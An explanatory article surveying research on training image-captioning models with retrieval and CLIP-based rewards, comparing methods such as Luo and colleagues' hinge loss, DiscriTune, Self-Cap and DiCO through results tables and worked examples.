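| Training | CIDEr | Colour | Number | Relation | Different captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.8 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2,982 |
| CIDEr reward only | 113.3 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 2,640 |
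| λ = 1 | 114.1 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 3,235 |
| λ = 5 | 110.3 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 4,089 |
| λ = 10 | 105.5 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 5.4 | 4,471 |

CIDEr training had greatly reduced the model's accuracy on colour, and the retrieval reward restored it. People mention colours inconsistently, so CIDEr gives little reward for them, but a colour can rule out many distractors. "A double decker bus parked in front of a building" became "a blue double decker bus", and at λ = 10 the caption also described the building as brick. Counting improved too, with "a couple of people" on skis becoming "two people". SPICE lowers the score for details that no reference caption supports, so the model can't have been adding colours and numbers at random. Accuracy on relations between objects fell slightly as λ rose.

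The captions also became a little longer, from an average of 9.2 words to 9.8 at λ = 10. An extra 0.6 words leaves little room for more detail, so much of the gain must have come from replacing generic words.

### Why a small λ might raise CIDEr

Setting λ = 1 raised CIDEr, which surprised Luo and colleagues, since a model that no longer trains for CIDEr alone would be expected to score lower on it. They presume that the extra term helps reinforcement learning escape poorer solutions, but they did not test this.

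The retrieval reward could plausibly raise CIDEr by changing which captions the model samples. A detail that two of the five reference captions share can raise CIDEr, as in the worked example with rare words in the first section. But CIDEr can reward such a detail only if the model samples it, and CIDEr training concentrates the model's probability on one safe sentence. With the retrieval reward, the model samples specific captions more often, and CIDEr can then reward the ones that agree with the references. At λ = 10 the retrieval loss dominates, and the model is rewarded for details that only one writer mentioned, or none. If this explanation is right, CIDEr should rise and then fall as λ grows, as it did.

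Another possible explanation is that the baseline had room to improve. Luo (2021) repeats these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images*, and notes that the training settings may not have been optimal. If so, almost any useful extra signal might have helped, and the benefit could shrink with better tuning.

The gain is also small, at 1.7 points on the 1,000 test images, 0.7 on the 5,000 validation images and 0.8 on the test images of the standard split. Luo and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, but other groups found gains of one or two points with similar rewards. It seems that a mild retrieval reward need not lower CIDEr, though an improvement is less certain.

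### High retrieval scores for poor captions

The λ = 10 model is the one from the previous section whose captions work better than human captions for the retrieval model, but much less well for people. The reward pushed the captions towards whatever the retrieval model responds to, which only partly overlaps with what helps a person.

Luo and colleagues' results for a second captioning model, FC, suggest one reason. FC is the weaker captioner, with a CIDEr of 88.0 against Att2in's 105.5 on the validation images at λ = 10. Yet the retrieval model chose the right image for 88.7% of FC's captions and 83.7% of Att2in's. With human judges, on 300 pairs, FC's captions passed the four-out-of-five test slightly less often than Att2in's, at 62.7% against 65.1%.

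FC and the retrieval model take the same vector from a recognition network as input, while Att2in uses features of separate regions. FC therefore generates captions from the same image information that the retrieval model uses, which probably makes them easier for that model to match to the image.

The second retrieval model from the previous section gave almost the same accuracies (88.0% and 83.5%), but it has the same input and design, so it would share this bias.

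The most obvious failure is repetition. For the image of the plane at dusk, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a plane is flying in the sky". At λ = 1 the caption became "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset", which is better. At λ = 10 it became the "sunset of a sunset" caption quoted in the previous section. The λ = 10 model also wrote "a blue and blue airplane" and "a dirty bathroom with a toilet and a dirty".

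The way Luo and colleagues trained the retrieval model explains this. They used human captions paired with right and wrong images, so even the wrong captions were good sentences about other pictures. The model never had to learn that "a sunset of a sunset" is a worse description than "a sunset". If a second "sunset" moves the caption's vector a little closer to the image's, the retrieval loss falls. CIDEr-D doesn't reward the repetition and lowers the score for the phrases it disrupts, but at λ = 10 a small drop in the loss outweighs this.

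A lower λ reduces the problem without removing its cause. Factual errors can also appear at λ = 1. In one of the failures that Luo and colleagues list, "a helicopter is flying in the sky" became "a fighter jet flying in the sky". Fighter jets may be rarer than helicopters in COCO, and the reward checks the claim only through the retrieval model and the overlap with five captions.

### Why the batch has to be large

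The retrieval loss compares a caption only with the other images in its batch. If none of them looks like the target, even a bland caption clears the margin. *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* points out that the captioning model then gets the same credit as it would for a distinctive caption, and that this happens more often with small batches.

A larger random batch is more likely to include images similar to the target. If 1,000 of the 113,287 training images are living rooms much like the target, a batch of 128 has about a two in three chance of containing at least one of them, and a batch of 16 has about a one in eight chance. If only 100 images are that similar, the chances fall to about one in nine and one in seventy-five. With random batches, the model therefore learns to distinguish a living room from an unrelated image, such as one of a giraffe,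 more often than from another living room.

The same paper added Luo and colleagues' loss to two other captioning models and measured R@1 differently, using the captioning model itself for retrieval. R@1 rose from 50.8 to 60.2 for an older model without attention to image regions, and from 66.4 to 73.6 for a stronger one. Both scores fell sharply with smaller batches.

It addresses this by giving every image a fixed distractor, the most similar other image in the training set, which it finds before training by comparing feature vectors. It then adds a hinge loss for this distractor to the usual loss over the batch. A bland caption is therefore always tested against at least one similar image, whatever else the batch contains. Finding the distractors takes little time because it happens only once.

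With this addition, R@1 was 61.7 and 74.5 for the two models, only 1.5 and 0.9 points higher than with the original loss and within sampling error. The clearer benefit was that scores changed much less with batch size. CIDEr rose by 0.9 points over the CIDEr-only baseline for both models, but the number of different captions rose much more for the older model (from 2,713 to 3,040) than for the stronger one (from 3,589 to 3,612).

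### Unlabelled images and harder distractors

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, developed nearly the same reward at the same time. They used only the first part of the loss, which compares the caption with other images, and added it to CIDEr with a weight of 1. They also saw that a retrieval reward can be used on images without reference captions, because the correct match for a generated caption is the image it came from.

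This let them also train on COCO's unlabelled images. Half of each batch has reference captions and gets the full reward, and the other half gets only the retrieval reward. The retrieval reward doesn't favour good English, so the labelled half has to keep the sentences readable.

The unlabelled images also supply the distractors. For each labelled image, Liu and colleagues use the retrieval model to rank all the unlabelled images by how well they match a reference caption. They skip the 100 best matches and draw distractors at random from those ranked between 100 and 1,000.

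They skip the top of the list because many of those images also fit the caption. For "A long restaurant table with rattan rounded back chairs", some of the best matches were other pictures it could describe. Penalising the captioning model for failing to exclude them would often mean asking it for a distinction that a short caption can't express.

On the COCO test images, CIDEr was 112.7 with the CIDEr reward alone, 114.6 with the retrieval reward on labelled images, and 117.1 with the unlabelled images and chosen distractors. On Flickr30k, a smaller dataset, the three figures were 57.1, 61.7 and 65.0. Liu and colleagues also varied one setting at a time on COCO:

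| Setting | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Full method | 117.1 |
| Unlabelled images drawn at random | 114.6 |
| Distractors from the 100 best matches | 114.1 |
| Retrieval reward with weight 4 | 113.7 |
| Two unlabelled images per labelled one | 115.4 |
| Two labelled images per unlabelled one | 115.0 |
| Loss summed over all distractors, not just the hardest | 116.9 |
| Softmax loss over the batch | 114.5 |

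Adding randomly drawn unlabelled images gave a CIDEr score of 114.6, the same as using labelled images alone. The score improved only when Liu and colleagues used the unlabelled images as moderately hard distractors. Distractors that were too hard did slightly worse than random ones. The weight of the retrieval reward matters about as much as the choice of distractors, and the drop at a weight of 4 agrees with Luo and colleagues' results for large λ.

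These comparisons all use standard scores, so they identify the settings that bring captions closest to the references. The settings that make captions most distinctive could be different, as they were for λ. Liu and colleagues measured distinctiveness only for the full method, which raised R@1 from 27.5 to 33.0 and R@10 from 74.0 to 80.1. The share of captions that the model used for only one test image rose from 61.6% to 72.3%. The same retrieval model supplied the reward and computed the R@K scores, and no people took part in the evaluation, so the gain in R@K probably overstates how much difference a reader would notice.

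### Training the retrieval model as well

Luo and colleagues froze their retrieval model so that words would keep their ordinary meanings. If both models are trained, words may take on meanings that only those two models share. For example, the captioning model could learn to write "red" for everything blue, and the retrieval model could learn to match "red" with blue images. Retrieval scores would then be high, but people could not use the captions.

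Vered, Oren and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Image Captioning*, took the risk and trained the two together. They give the example of "field" coming to mean giraffes near a tree. To prevent this, they rely on CIDEr, which falls as soon as captions stray from what people wrote about the image. The training minimises

$$\lambda\, L(c,I) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CIDEr}(c),$$

where $L$ is a two-sided hinge loss like Luo and colleagues', with 127 random distractors but a margin of 1 instead of 0.2. The loss has a different scale from CIDEr, so λ is small here, between 0.0005 and 0.01.

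Vered and colleagues also changed how the captioning model learns from the retrieval loss. Self-critical training uses a single number per caption. Computing how the loss depends on each word would be more informative, but one can't differentiate through a sampled word because it is a discrete choice.

Their solution is partial sampling. In the published version, *Joint Optimization for Cooperative Image Captioning*, the captioning model passes on its full probability distribution over the vocabulary for a random fraction of the words (a quarter in the main experiments), so the retrieval loss has an exact derivative for those words. For the rest, the model passes on a sampled word, and the backward computation treats the sample as if it were the distribution, which gives an approximate derivative. CIDEr can only score complete sentences made of real words, so the CIDEr part of the training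 still uses reinforcement learning.

Giving the retrieval model a mix of distributions and sampled words during training worked better than giving it only one of them, and any fraction between a quarter and three quarters worked about equally well. A model that receives only distributions isn't trained on actual sentences, so it does badly on them at test time. Using only sampled words makes the gradients noisier.

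Luo's thesis reports that self-critical training did better than two similar ways of passing gradients through the words. This may be because the retrieval model was frozen. A retrieval model trained only with ordinary sentences can't be expected to respond sensibly to a blend of words, but one trained alongside the captioning model can learn to.

Vered and colleagues trained each method with several values of λ so that they could compare R@K at the same CIDEr. At a CIDEr of 120, Luo and colleagues' method had an R@1 of 16.1 and an R@10 of 55.8. Joint training with ordinary reinforcement learning raised these to 31.3 and 80.5, and partial sampling raised them further to 38.1 and 86.3. Most of the improvement came from training the retrieval model too.

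But the retrieval model that had trained with each captioning model also produced its R@K scores. A higher score can mean that the captions became more distinctive, or that the retrieval model got used to this particular captioning model's way of writing. Vered and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two. They took a captioning model trained by Luo and colleagues' method, froze it, and trained only the retrieval model on its captions. These are the results at a CIDEr of 113:

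| Training | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' method | 27.7 | 60.1 | 74.6 |
| Same captioning model, retrieval model trained further | 32.6 | 67.8 | 81.8 |
| Both trained together, reinforcement learning | 38.9 | 74.0 | 86.2 |

The captions are identical in the first two rows, yet R@10 rises by 7.2 points, over 60% of the total gain from joint training. For R@1, the share is slightly under half. The rest of the gain may come from better captions or from conventions that the two networks developed together, and R@K does not separate these two effects.

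The human evaluation suggests that readers gained little. Vered and colleagues used 300 of the hard image pairs and counted a pair as correct if most of five workers chose the target. Among models with a CIDEr of about 123, Luo and colleagues' method scored 72%, joint training with sampled words only scored 69%, and partial sampling scored 75%, compared with 85% for human captions. With 300 pairs, a difference of 3 points is less than one standard error. R@10 had risen by about 30 points at a similar CIDEr, but almost none of that gain appeared in the human evaluation.

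CIDEr kept the captions in recognisable English, so the extreme form of the private code did not appear, but a mild form could easily remain. If the captioning model always wrote "standing next to" for one kind of scene and "standing near" for another, both phrases would be correct and the CIDEr score would barely change. The retrieval model could learn this distinction, which a person would miss.

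Joint training may help more with fluency. Vered and colleagues chose models with an R@10 of about 80 and had workers pick the better-written of two captions. Compared with captions from joint training with sampled words only, captions from partial sampling scored 20% higher and captions from Luo and colleagues' method scored 9% lower. Luo and colleagues' method needs a heavy retrieval weight to reach that R@10, and a heavy weight produces repetition. But each captioning model's R@10 was measured with its own retrieval model, and the jointly trained retrieval models had already adapted to the captions. Jointly trained captioning models could therefore reach 80 with less distinctive sentences, and this easier target may explain some of the better English.

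## Retrieval rewards from CLIP, without reference captions

Luo and colleagues used a retrieval model trained to match images and captions from COCO, whose training split has about 566,000 image-caption pairs. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so it responds to many words and kinds of picture that are rare or absent in COCO. Researchers can also use it as a reward without first training a retrieval model.

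Several groups also dropped CIDEr when they adopted CLIP rewards. Without CIDEr, a model can train entirely on images that have no reference captions, whereas Liu and colleagues still needed captions for half of each batch. But CIDEr had also kept the captions readable. CLIP does this poorly because, like the earlier retrieval models, its training didn't require it to distinguish a good sentence from a jumble of the right keywords.

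People often confuse two rewards based on CLIP. A similarity reward measures only how well a caption fits its own image, while a discriminative reward measures how much better the caption fits that image than it fits a set of distractors.

### Similarity to the caption's own image

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used plain similarity. If $s(I,c)$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for image $I$ and caption $c$, their reward is

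$$R_{\text{sim}}(I,c) = 2.5 \times \max\bigl(s(I,c),\,0\bigr).$$

This formula is CLIPScore (CLIP-S), which other researchers had designed to evaluate captions. The training is self-critical, but it compares a caption from beam search, rather than a randomly sampled one, with the greedy caption. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at each word.

Cho and colleagues trained a Transformer on COCO for 15 epochs with cross-entropy, then for 25 more with one of several rewards. They computed R@K with CLIP on the 5,000 test images.

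| Reward | CIDEr | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, cross-entropy only | 110.3 | 21.8 | 58.0 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 58.2 |
| CIDEr plus CLIP similarity | 124.6 | 24.4 | 63.1 |
| CLIP similarity | 11.2 | 42.5 | 82.2 |
| CLIP similarity plus grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 75.8 |

With similarity as the only reward, R@1 doubled and CIDEr fell almost to zero. The caption for a photograph of parked airliners mentions the planes and the fog but ends with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". Adding similarity to a CIDEr reward raised R@1 by only 3.5 points and left the CIDEr score almost unchanged. CIDEr varies much more between captions than CLIP-S does, so it probably dominated the sum.

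To fix the captions' grammar without going back to CIDEr as the reward, Cho and colleagues added a small network that reads CLIP's vector for a caption and outputs $g(c)$, the probability that the caption is grammatical. They trained it jointly with CLIP's text encoder on reference captions and on copies corrupted by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. The new reward, $2R_{\text{sim}} + g$, recovered 60 points of CIDEr but lost about a third of the gain in R@1.

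Part of the remaining loss in CIDEr comes from how little the COCO references mention. Cho and colleagues collected longer captions for 1,000 images, asking people to describe the background, the objects and the relations between them. Against these references, the model with the grammar reward scored 19.3 CIDEr and the CIDEr-trained model scored 12.8.

Mechanical Turk workers also preferred the grammar version to the CIDEr-trained model, by 51.0% to 30.8% (the rest were ties). They preferred it to the model trained only with cross-entropy by 49.0% to 41.8%, but with 500 judgements that gap could be chance. Both comparisons used 50 images, and the workers chose the better caption without having to identify an image from it.

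### Comparison with distractors

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, put the other images into the reward. They write $m(I,c)$ for the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption. With a set $D$ of distractors, the reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}}(I,c) = \log \frac{e^{m(I,c)}}{\sum_{I' \in D \cup \{I\}} e^{m(I',c)}}.$$

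The fraction turns CLIP's scores into a probability for each image. The reward is the log probability of the correct image, so it is at most 0.

Suppose "a living room with a couch" scores 5.0 with its own image and 4.8 with a single distractor, another living room. "A room with a Persian rug" scores 4.5 with its own image, because the rug fills only part of the picture, and 2.5 with the distractor, which has no rug. For vectors of equal length, a similarity reward is higher for the couch caption, because 5.0 is more than 4.5. The discriminative reward is higher for the rug caption, at −0.13 compared with −0.60 for the couch caption.

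In practice the two rewards may often agree. CLIP's own training raised the similarity of each image to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in a batch, so specific captions already tend to have higher similarity than vague ones. When Dessì and colleagues trained the same captioning model with different rewards, the share of captions that retrieved their own image from 100 candidates hardly changed:

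| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 85.2 |
| 1 if CLIP ranks the right image first, otherwise 0 | 85.3 |
| Log probability of the right image | 86.2 |

The test used the validation images of Flickr30k, about 1,000 in all, so a one-point difference is within sampling error. In a separate test of baselines, Dessì and colleagues report 97.8 accuracy for what appears to be the same configuration as the last row, and they do not explain why the two figures differ. Their ablation is therefore weak evidence that comparing images helps.

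Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024) provide better evidence in *Distinctive Image Captioning*. They trained one model with a reward that compares a caption only with rival captions for the same image, and another with a reward that also compares the image with other images, including similar ones. R@1 was 31.5 without the comparison between images and 35.2 with it, a difference of almost four standard errors on 5,000 captions. CIDEr was 78.5 without the comparison and 76.1 with it. This experiment used harder distractors than the random ones Dessì and colleagues used, which may be why the benefit was easier to see.

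### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar images

Dessì and colleagues call their method DiscriTune. Most of their experiments start from ClipCap, which passes CLIP's image features to the language model GPT-2. They used one version of ClipCap that others had trained on COCO and one trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million web images. The captions in that set come from alt text, the descriptions web pages attach to images.

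Each training step uses a batch of 100 images, so every image has 99 random distractors. ClipCap writes a caption for each image, and a frozen CLIP scores the caption against all 100 images. The update uses the reward minus a running average of past rewards. Training updates GPT-2 and the small network that feeds image features into it, without using any reference captions.

Each cell in the table gives the score before and after this training. Accuracy is R@1 with a pool of only 100 images. The images from nocaps, a dataset for testing captioning models on unfamiliar objects, show only objects that COCO lacks.

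| Test images | Accuracy, COCO version | CIDEr, COCO version | Accuracy, web version | CIDEr, web version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 74.2 → 84.8 | 108.6 → 105.4 | 73.4 → 81.6 | 37.0 → 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | 73.0 → 83.6 | 23.7 → 28.0 | 82.5 → 94.4 | 87.2 → 55.3 |
| Flickr30k | 65.9 → 79.4 | 41.7 → 44.8 | 76.7 → 87.8 | 27.6 → 36.4 |
| nocaps, new objects | 73.9 → 82.5 | 51.7 → 57.1 | 73.6 → 88.7 | 36.6 → 54.0 |

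Retrieval improved on every dataset. CIDEr fell on the dataset whose captions the model had originally learned to imitate and rose on all the others. Dessì and colleagues attribute this to the model losing habits specific to one dataset. For instance, Conceptual Captions replaces place names with general terms, and ClipCap had picked up phrases like "tourist attraction", which match captions in that dataset but not in others.

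On COCO, ClipCap lost just 3 points of CIDEr and gained 10.6 points of accuracy, but that version had only had cross-entropy training before this. Dessì and colleagues also applied the method to CaMEL, a captioning model already trained on CIDEr. Its CIDEr on COCO fell from 128.6 to 117.7, while on Flickr30k it rose slightly, from 58.4 to 59.1. A model that has already learned to match the consensus of the COCO references has more CIDEr to lose when the reward stops depending on them.

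ClipCap and the retrieval model both use CLIP's image encoder, which raises the same doubt as the shared image features in the previous section. BLIP, a captioning model with a different image encoder, provides a partial check, though CLIP still judged its captions. BLIP's accuracy on Flickr30k rose from 75.1 to 80.8 and its CIDEr from 70.6 to 74.8. The accuracy gain is less than half that of the COCO version of ClipCap, but BLIP was trained this way for only one epoch instead of twenty.

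Dessì and colleagues saw none of the repetition and broken grammar that Cho and colleagues got from rewarding plain similarity. They attribute this to starting from models that already wrote fluently. Their very small learning rate of $10^{-7}$ also limits how far a model can drift. The reward itself may help too, because once CLIP gives nearly all the probability to the right image, the log probability is close to 0 and can barely increase, whereas adding a keyword can still raise plain similarity. No experiment separates these explanations.

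### People choosing among ten web images

Dessì and colleagues also tested whether the captions help people identify images. They took 500 images from Conceptual Captions and gave each one nine distractors, chosen from the images nearest to it according to CLIP's encoder, excluding near-duplicates. Mechanical Turk workers saw all ten images with one caption and clicked on the image that fitted it best.

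| Captions | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| ClipCap | 36.2% |
| Original web captions | 42.8% |
| ClipCap after discriminative training | 47.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The 11.4-point gain over ClipCap is about 3.7 standard errors, counting one answer per image and treating the results as independent. The lead over the human captions is only about 1.5 standard errors.

That lead also means less than it seems to, because the human captions are alt text from web pages. One reads "digital art selected for the #", and ClipCap reproduced it exactly. The trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", which describes things a reader could look for in the image. The result may not carry over to COCO, where people wrote the reference captions to describe the images. Those captions did much better than machine captions in Luo and colleagues' test.

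Dessì and colleagues listed the adjectives most typical of each set of captions for the full test set. The list begins with "new", "other" and "musical" for the web captions, and with "young", "old" and "biological" for ClipCap. After discriminative training, it begins with "red", "green" and "blue". Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward had also brought colours back, although it used a different retrieval model and was mixed with CIDEr.

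### Harder distractors and false details

Training with distractors similar to the target barely improved accuracy on COCO, although one would expect it to teach the model finer distinctions than easier, random distractors do. Dessì and colleagues replaced 5 or 10 of the 99 random distractors with the images nearest to the target according to CLIP. For the COCO version of ClipCap, accuracy on COCO rose from 84.8 to 84.9 with five and 85.2 with ten, while CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 100.3 and 98.7. Accuracy on Conceptual Captions fell from 83.6 to 82.0 with ten. They suspect that the harder task led the model to fit quirks of the frozen retrieval model.

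They measured this accuracy with random distractors, however, so the test could barely show whether a model had learned to tell similar living rooms apart. ImageCoDe, which has sets of ten very similar images, many of them neighbouring video frames, would be a fairer test. Dessì and colleagues used it only for models trained with random distractors. Discriminative training raised accuracy there from 28.7% to 34.0% for the COCO version of ClipCap and from 26.8% to 36.2% for the web version, but only from 24.0% to 24.7% for BLIP. Training with random distractors can therefore teach a model some fine detail, but not reliably.

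A caption can also pass such tests when it is wrong. In the experiment with people, the trained model wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, and workers found the right image. An invented detail can also help by itself. If CLIP associates surfboards with beaches, adding "with a surfboard" to a caption of an empty beach may move it closer to that image and further from 99 images of kitchens, streets and animals.

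Gaur and colleagues found that training on a retrieval reward tends to make captions less faithful to the image and can lead to hallucination, where a caption describes things that are not there. They trace this problem to the data captioning models first learn from, which is either noisy alt text or generic human descriptions.

Gaur and colleagues therefore improve the cross-entropy stage before training on the retrieval reward, so that the model starts with more detailed captions. They then follow a curriculum in the retrieval stage. They report that the combination did 14.4% to 19.5% better than ordinary training on a retrieval reward.

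Starting with a model trained on richer captions plausibly helps because a reward can only reinforce what the model samples. A model trained only on generic captions samples few accurate details, so the retrieval reward may reinforce any unusual words that distinguish the images, even if they are inaccurate.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) avoids reference captions in another way. It is motivated by the observation that asking vision-language models for more detail can increase hallucination. Its objective, SimLoss, aligns the model's representation of an image with a vector from a frozen image-embedding model. These vectors already capture which images look alike, so the alignment should preserve the information that distinguishes them. The embedding model is used only during training.

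### Reference captions as a guard on the language

Chaffin and colleagues argue that reference captions are still useful even though a CLIP reward does not require them. They use the references in three ways.

They first train a discriminator, a small network that takes CLIP's vector for a caption as input and estimates the probability $P_D(c)$ that a person wrote it. Cho and colleagues' grammar network stays fixed after training, but the discriminator keeps learning from the captioning model's latest output. If the model starts to overuse a phrase, the discriminator can learn that the phrase marks machine captions and lower their reward. With the grammar network, captions tended to end in stock phrases such as "in the background", which are grammatical and get high CLIP scores.

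The references also serve as rivals inside a two-way contrastive reward. For a caption $c$ of image $I$, this reward is approximately

$$r(c) \approx \Bigl[s(I,c) - \max_{c' \ne c} s(I,c')\Bigr] + \Bigl[s(I,c) - \max_{I' \ne I} s(I',c)\Bigr],$$

where $c'$ runs over the other captions in the batch, both human and generated, and $I'$ over the other images, including similar ones found in advance. The exact version replaces each maximum with a smooth approximation. It resembles Luo and colleagues' hinge loss, but without a margin beyond which the caption has nothing more to gain. The total reward is $0.94\,r(c) + 0.06\,P_D(c)$.

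The discriminator's small weight is enough to change which caption scores higher because the captions' similarities to the image differ so little. Suppose a readable caption has $r = 0.05$ and $P_D = 0.9$, and a repetitive one has $r = 0.08$ and $P_D = 0.1$. Their total rewards are 0.101 and 0.081, so the readable caption scores higher even though it matches the image less well.

Finally, Chaffin and colleagues treat each reference caption as if the model had generated it. They compute the caption's reward and weight its cross-entropy loss by that reward, so the model learns more from references that identify their image. A vague reference can have a negative reward, and training then makes it less probable. They warn that making well-written sentences less probable can cause a model to unlearn grammar, which is another reason to include the discriminator.

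They tested these parts on a small version of OFA, a general vision-language model, with CLIP as the retrieval model. The last two rows use Cho and colleagues' similarity reward with a greedy baseline.

| Training | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 109.0 | 17.1 |
| Cross-entropy weighted by the reward | 110.2 | 20.5 |
| Weighted cross-entropy and generated captions | 86.2 | 33.8 |
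| Generated captions only | 76.1 | 35.2 |
| Similarity reward with discriminator | 46.2 | 34.7 |
| Similarity reward with grammar network | 41.2 | 31.8 |

On its own, weighting the references raised R@1 by 3.4 points without lowering CIDEr. The gain is modest because the model still only imitates what people wrote. Larger gains required learning from generated captions. Adding the weighted references to that training recovered 10 points of CIDEr and lowered R@1 by only 1.4 points.

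The discriminator beat the grammar network on both measures, but better captions don't fully explain its advantage in R@1. Cho and colleagues' method alters CLIP's text encoder during training, while the discriminator leaves CLIP unchanged, so the model trained with the discriminator received its reward from the same CLIP model that later computed its R@1.

### Self-Cap: training CLIP on bad captions

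In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model instead of adding a second term. Their method, Self-Cap, has two stages.

To gather examples of the reward failing, they first trained one captioning model on CLIP-S and another on PAC-S, a similar score from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions, and collected the repetitive captions these models produced. Then they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with these captions as extra wrong answers. For a batch of $N$ images, CLIP has to pick each image's reference caption out of $3N$ texts, which are the $N$ references and two repetitive captions per image. The repetitive captions name the right objects, so CLIP can reject them only by becoming sensitive to how they are written.

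In the second stage, the improved CLIP supplies a similarity reward for self-critical training. This reward uses no distractor images. The baseline is the average reward of the captions that beam search generates for the same image.

Sentences from the two failed models were much better training material than artificially corrupted captions. The final captioning model had a CIDEr of 81.4 when trained with the failed models' sentences, but only 41.2 when Moratelli and colleagues instead corrupted reference captions by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words. Captioning models exploit a reward in ways that random corruption is unlikely to reproduce.

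With image features from ViT-B/32, one of CLIP's image encoders, Self-Cap reached an R@1 of 47.1, compared with 25.7 for the same model trained on CIDEr. Its CIDEr score was lower, at 81.4 compared with 129.0. With ViT-L/14, a larger encoder, R@1 was 44.7 compared with 23.9, and CIDEr was 82.7 compared with 143.3.

The larger encoder gave a slightly higher CIDEr but a lower R@1. The retrieval model in these tests also uses ViT-B/32, so shared image features may again give the smaller encoder an advantage. Shared features can't fully explain the gains, though, because R@1 nearly doubled with the larger encoder too.

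### DiCO: staying close to the starting model

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) presents DiCO, which adapts a technique for training language models on human preferences. DiCO replaces the human preferences with a CLIP-based score and does not use reinforcement learning.

1. The model generates five captions for an image by beam search.
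2. PAC-S or CLIP-S scores them. The best is the winner $c_w$ and the other four are losers $c_1, \dots, c_4$.
3. Each loser gets a weight $\gamma_i$ according to how far its score falls below the winner's. The weights add up to 1, and a loser that scores 0.01 lower than another gets about 20 times its weight.
4. The model minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\, d), \qquad d = \log\frac{p_\theta(c_w)}{p_0(c_w)} - \sum_i \gamma_i \log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p_0(c_i)},$$

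where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under the frozen model from which it started, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable and the losers less probable than they were at the start. It also limits the change, because the strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta d)$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. With $\beta = 0.2$, it falls from 0.5 at the start, when $d = 0$, to 0.12 when $d = 10$. Self-critical training on a similarity score has no such limit and keeps updating the model as long as some captions score higher than others.

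The Self-Cap and DiCO experiments use the same kind of captioning model, so their results with ViT-B/32 features are comparable. The last column counts repeated words per caption, including common words such as "a".

| Training | CIDEr | R@1 | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 112.4 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Self-critical, CIDEr | 129.0 | 25.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-critical, CLIP-S | 1.1 | 43.4 | 11.2 |
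| Self-critical, PAC-S | 40.7 | 50.0 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| DiCO, PAC-S | 84.8 | 52.9 | 1.9 |

DiCO did better than Self-Cap on all three measures. It also retrieved more images than self-critical training with the same PAC-S reward, and its CIDEr score was twice as high. Captions can therefore be readable without being less distinctive, at least as measured by CLIP. For one photograph, self-critical training produced "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors in a garden", in which the repeated words don't help to find the image, while DiCO produced "A rusted scissors sticking out of a metal fence".

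Even so, DiCO's CIDEr is 44 points below that of the model trained on CIDEr. The number of losers gives some control over this price. These are the results with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder:

| Training | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the starting point | 126.6 | 27.7 |
| DiCO, 1 loser | 109.5 | 41.4 |
| DiCO, 2 losers | 99.9 | 46.2 |
| DiCO, 4 losers | 89.1 | 50.9 |
| DiCO, 7 losers | 86.5 | 50.5 |

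The first 13.7-point gain in R@1 lowered CIDEr by 17 points. The next 9.5-point gain lowered it by another 20, and using more than four losing captions only worsened the results. A higher $\beta$ keeps CIDEr up and lowers the CLIP-based scores, as expected from a stronger tie to the starting model.

In DiCO's human evaluation, users saw 1,000 COCO test images, each with two captions, and chose the caption that would be more helpful to someone who could not see the image. They could call the captions equal, which counted as half a vote for each. DiCO's captions received 55.4% of the votes against captions from self-critical training on PAC-S, and 58.7% against captions from Cho and colleagues' grammar version.

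Against BLIP-2, a much larger captioning model, DiCO received 50.9%, which is effectively a tie. Yet CLIP found the right image much more often from DiCO's captions, with an R@1 of 50.9 compared with 31.4 for BLIP-2. Helpfulness covers more than distinctiveness, and BLIP-2 may have made up for less distinctive captions by being more accurate. But if people find both models' captions equally helpful despite this gap, much of the gain in R@1 may be worth little to a reader.

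## Retrieval rewards for long captions from large vision-language models

The captions discussed so far are about ten words long. A large vision-language model, which is a large language model that also takes images as input, can write much longer ones. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote an average of 348 words per image when prompted to describe 400 images in detail. A caption of that length can mention the couch, the rug and the wooden floor together. The model's main faults are then leaving out things that are visible and adding things that are not there.

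Invented details are hard to remove from captions. The same paper examined captions from CapMAS, a five-stage pipeline that checks each claim against the image and rewrites the caption. In a typical finished caption, 7.0 of the 29.3 separate claims were still false.

CIDEr measures neither fault well. The length penalty in CIDEr-D removes over 99% of the similarity when a caption is 20 words longer than the reference. Ten-word references also contain so few details that most of the correct details in a long caption have no match.

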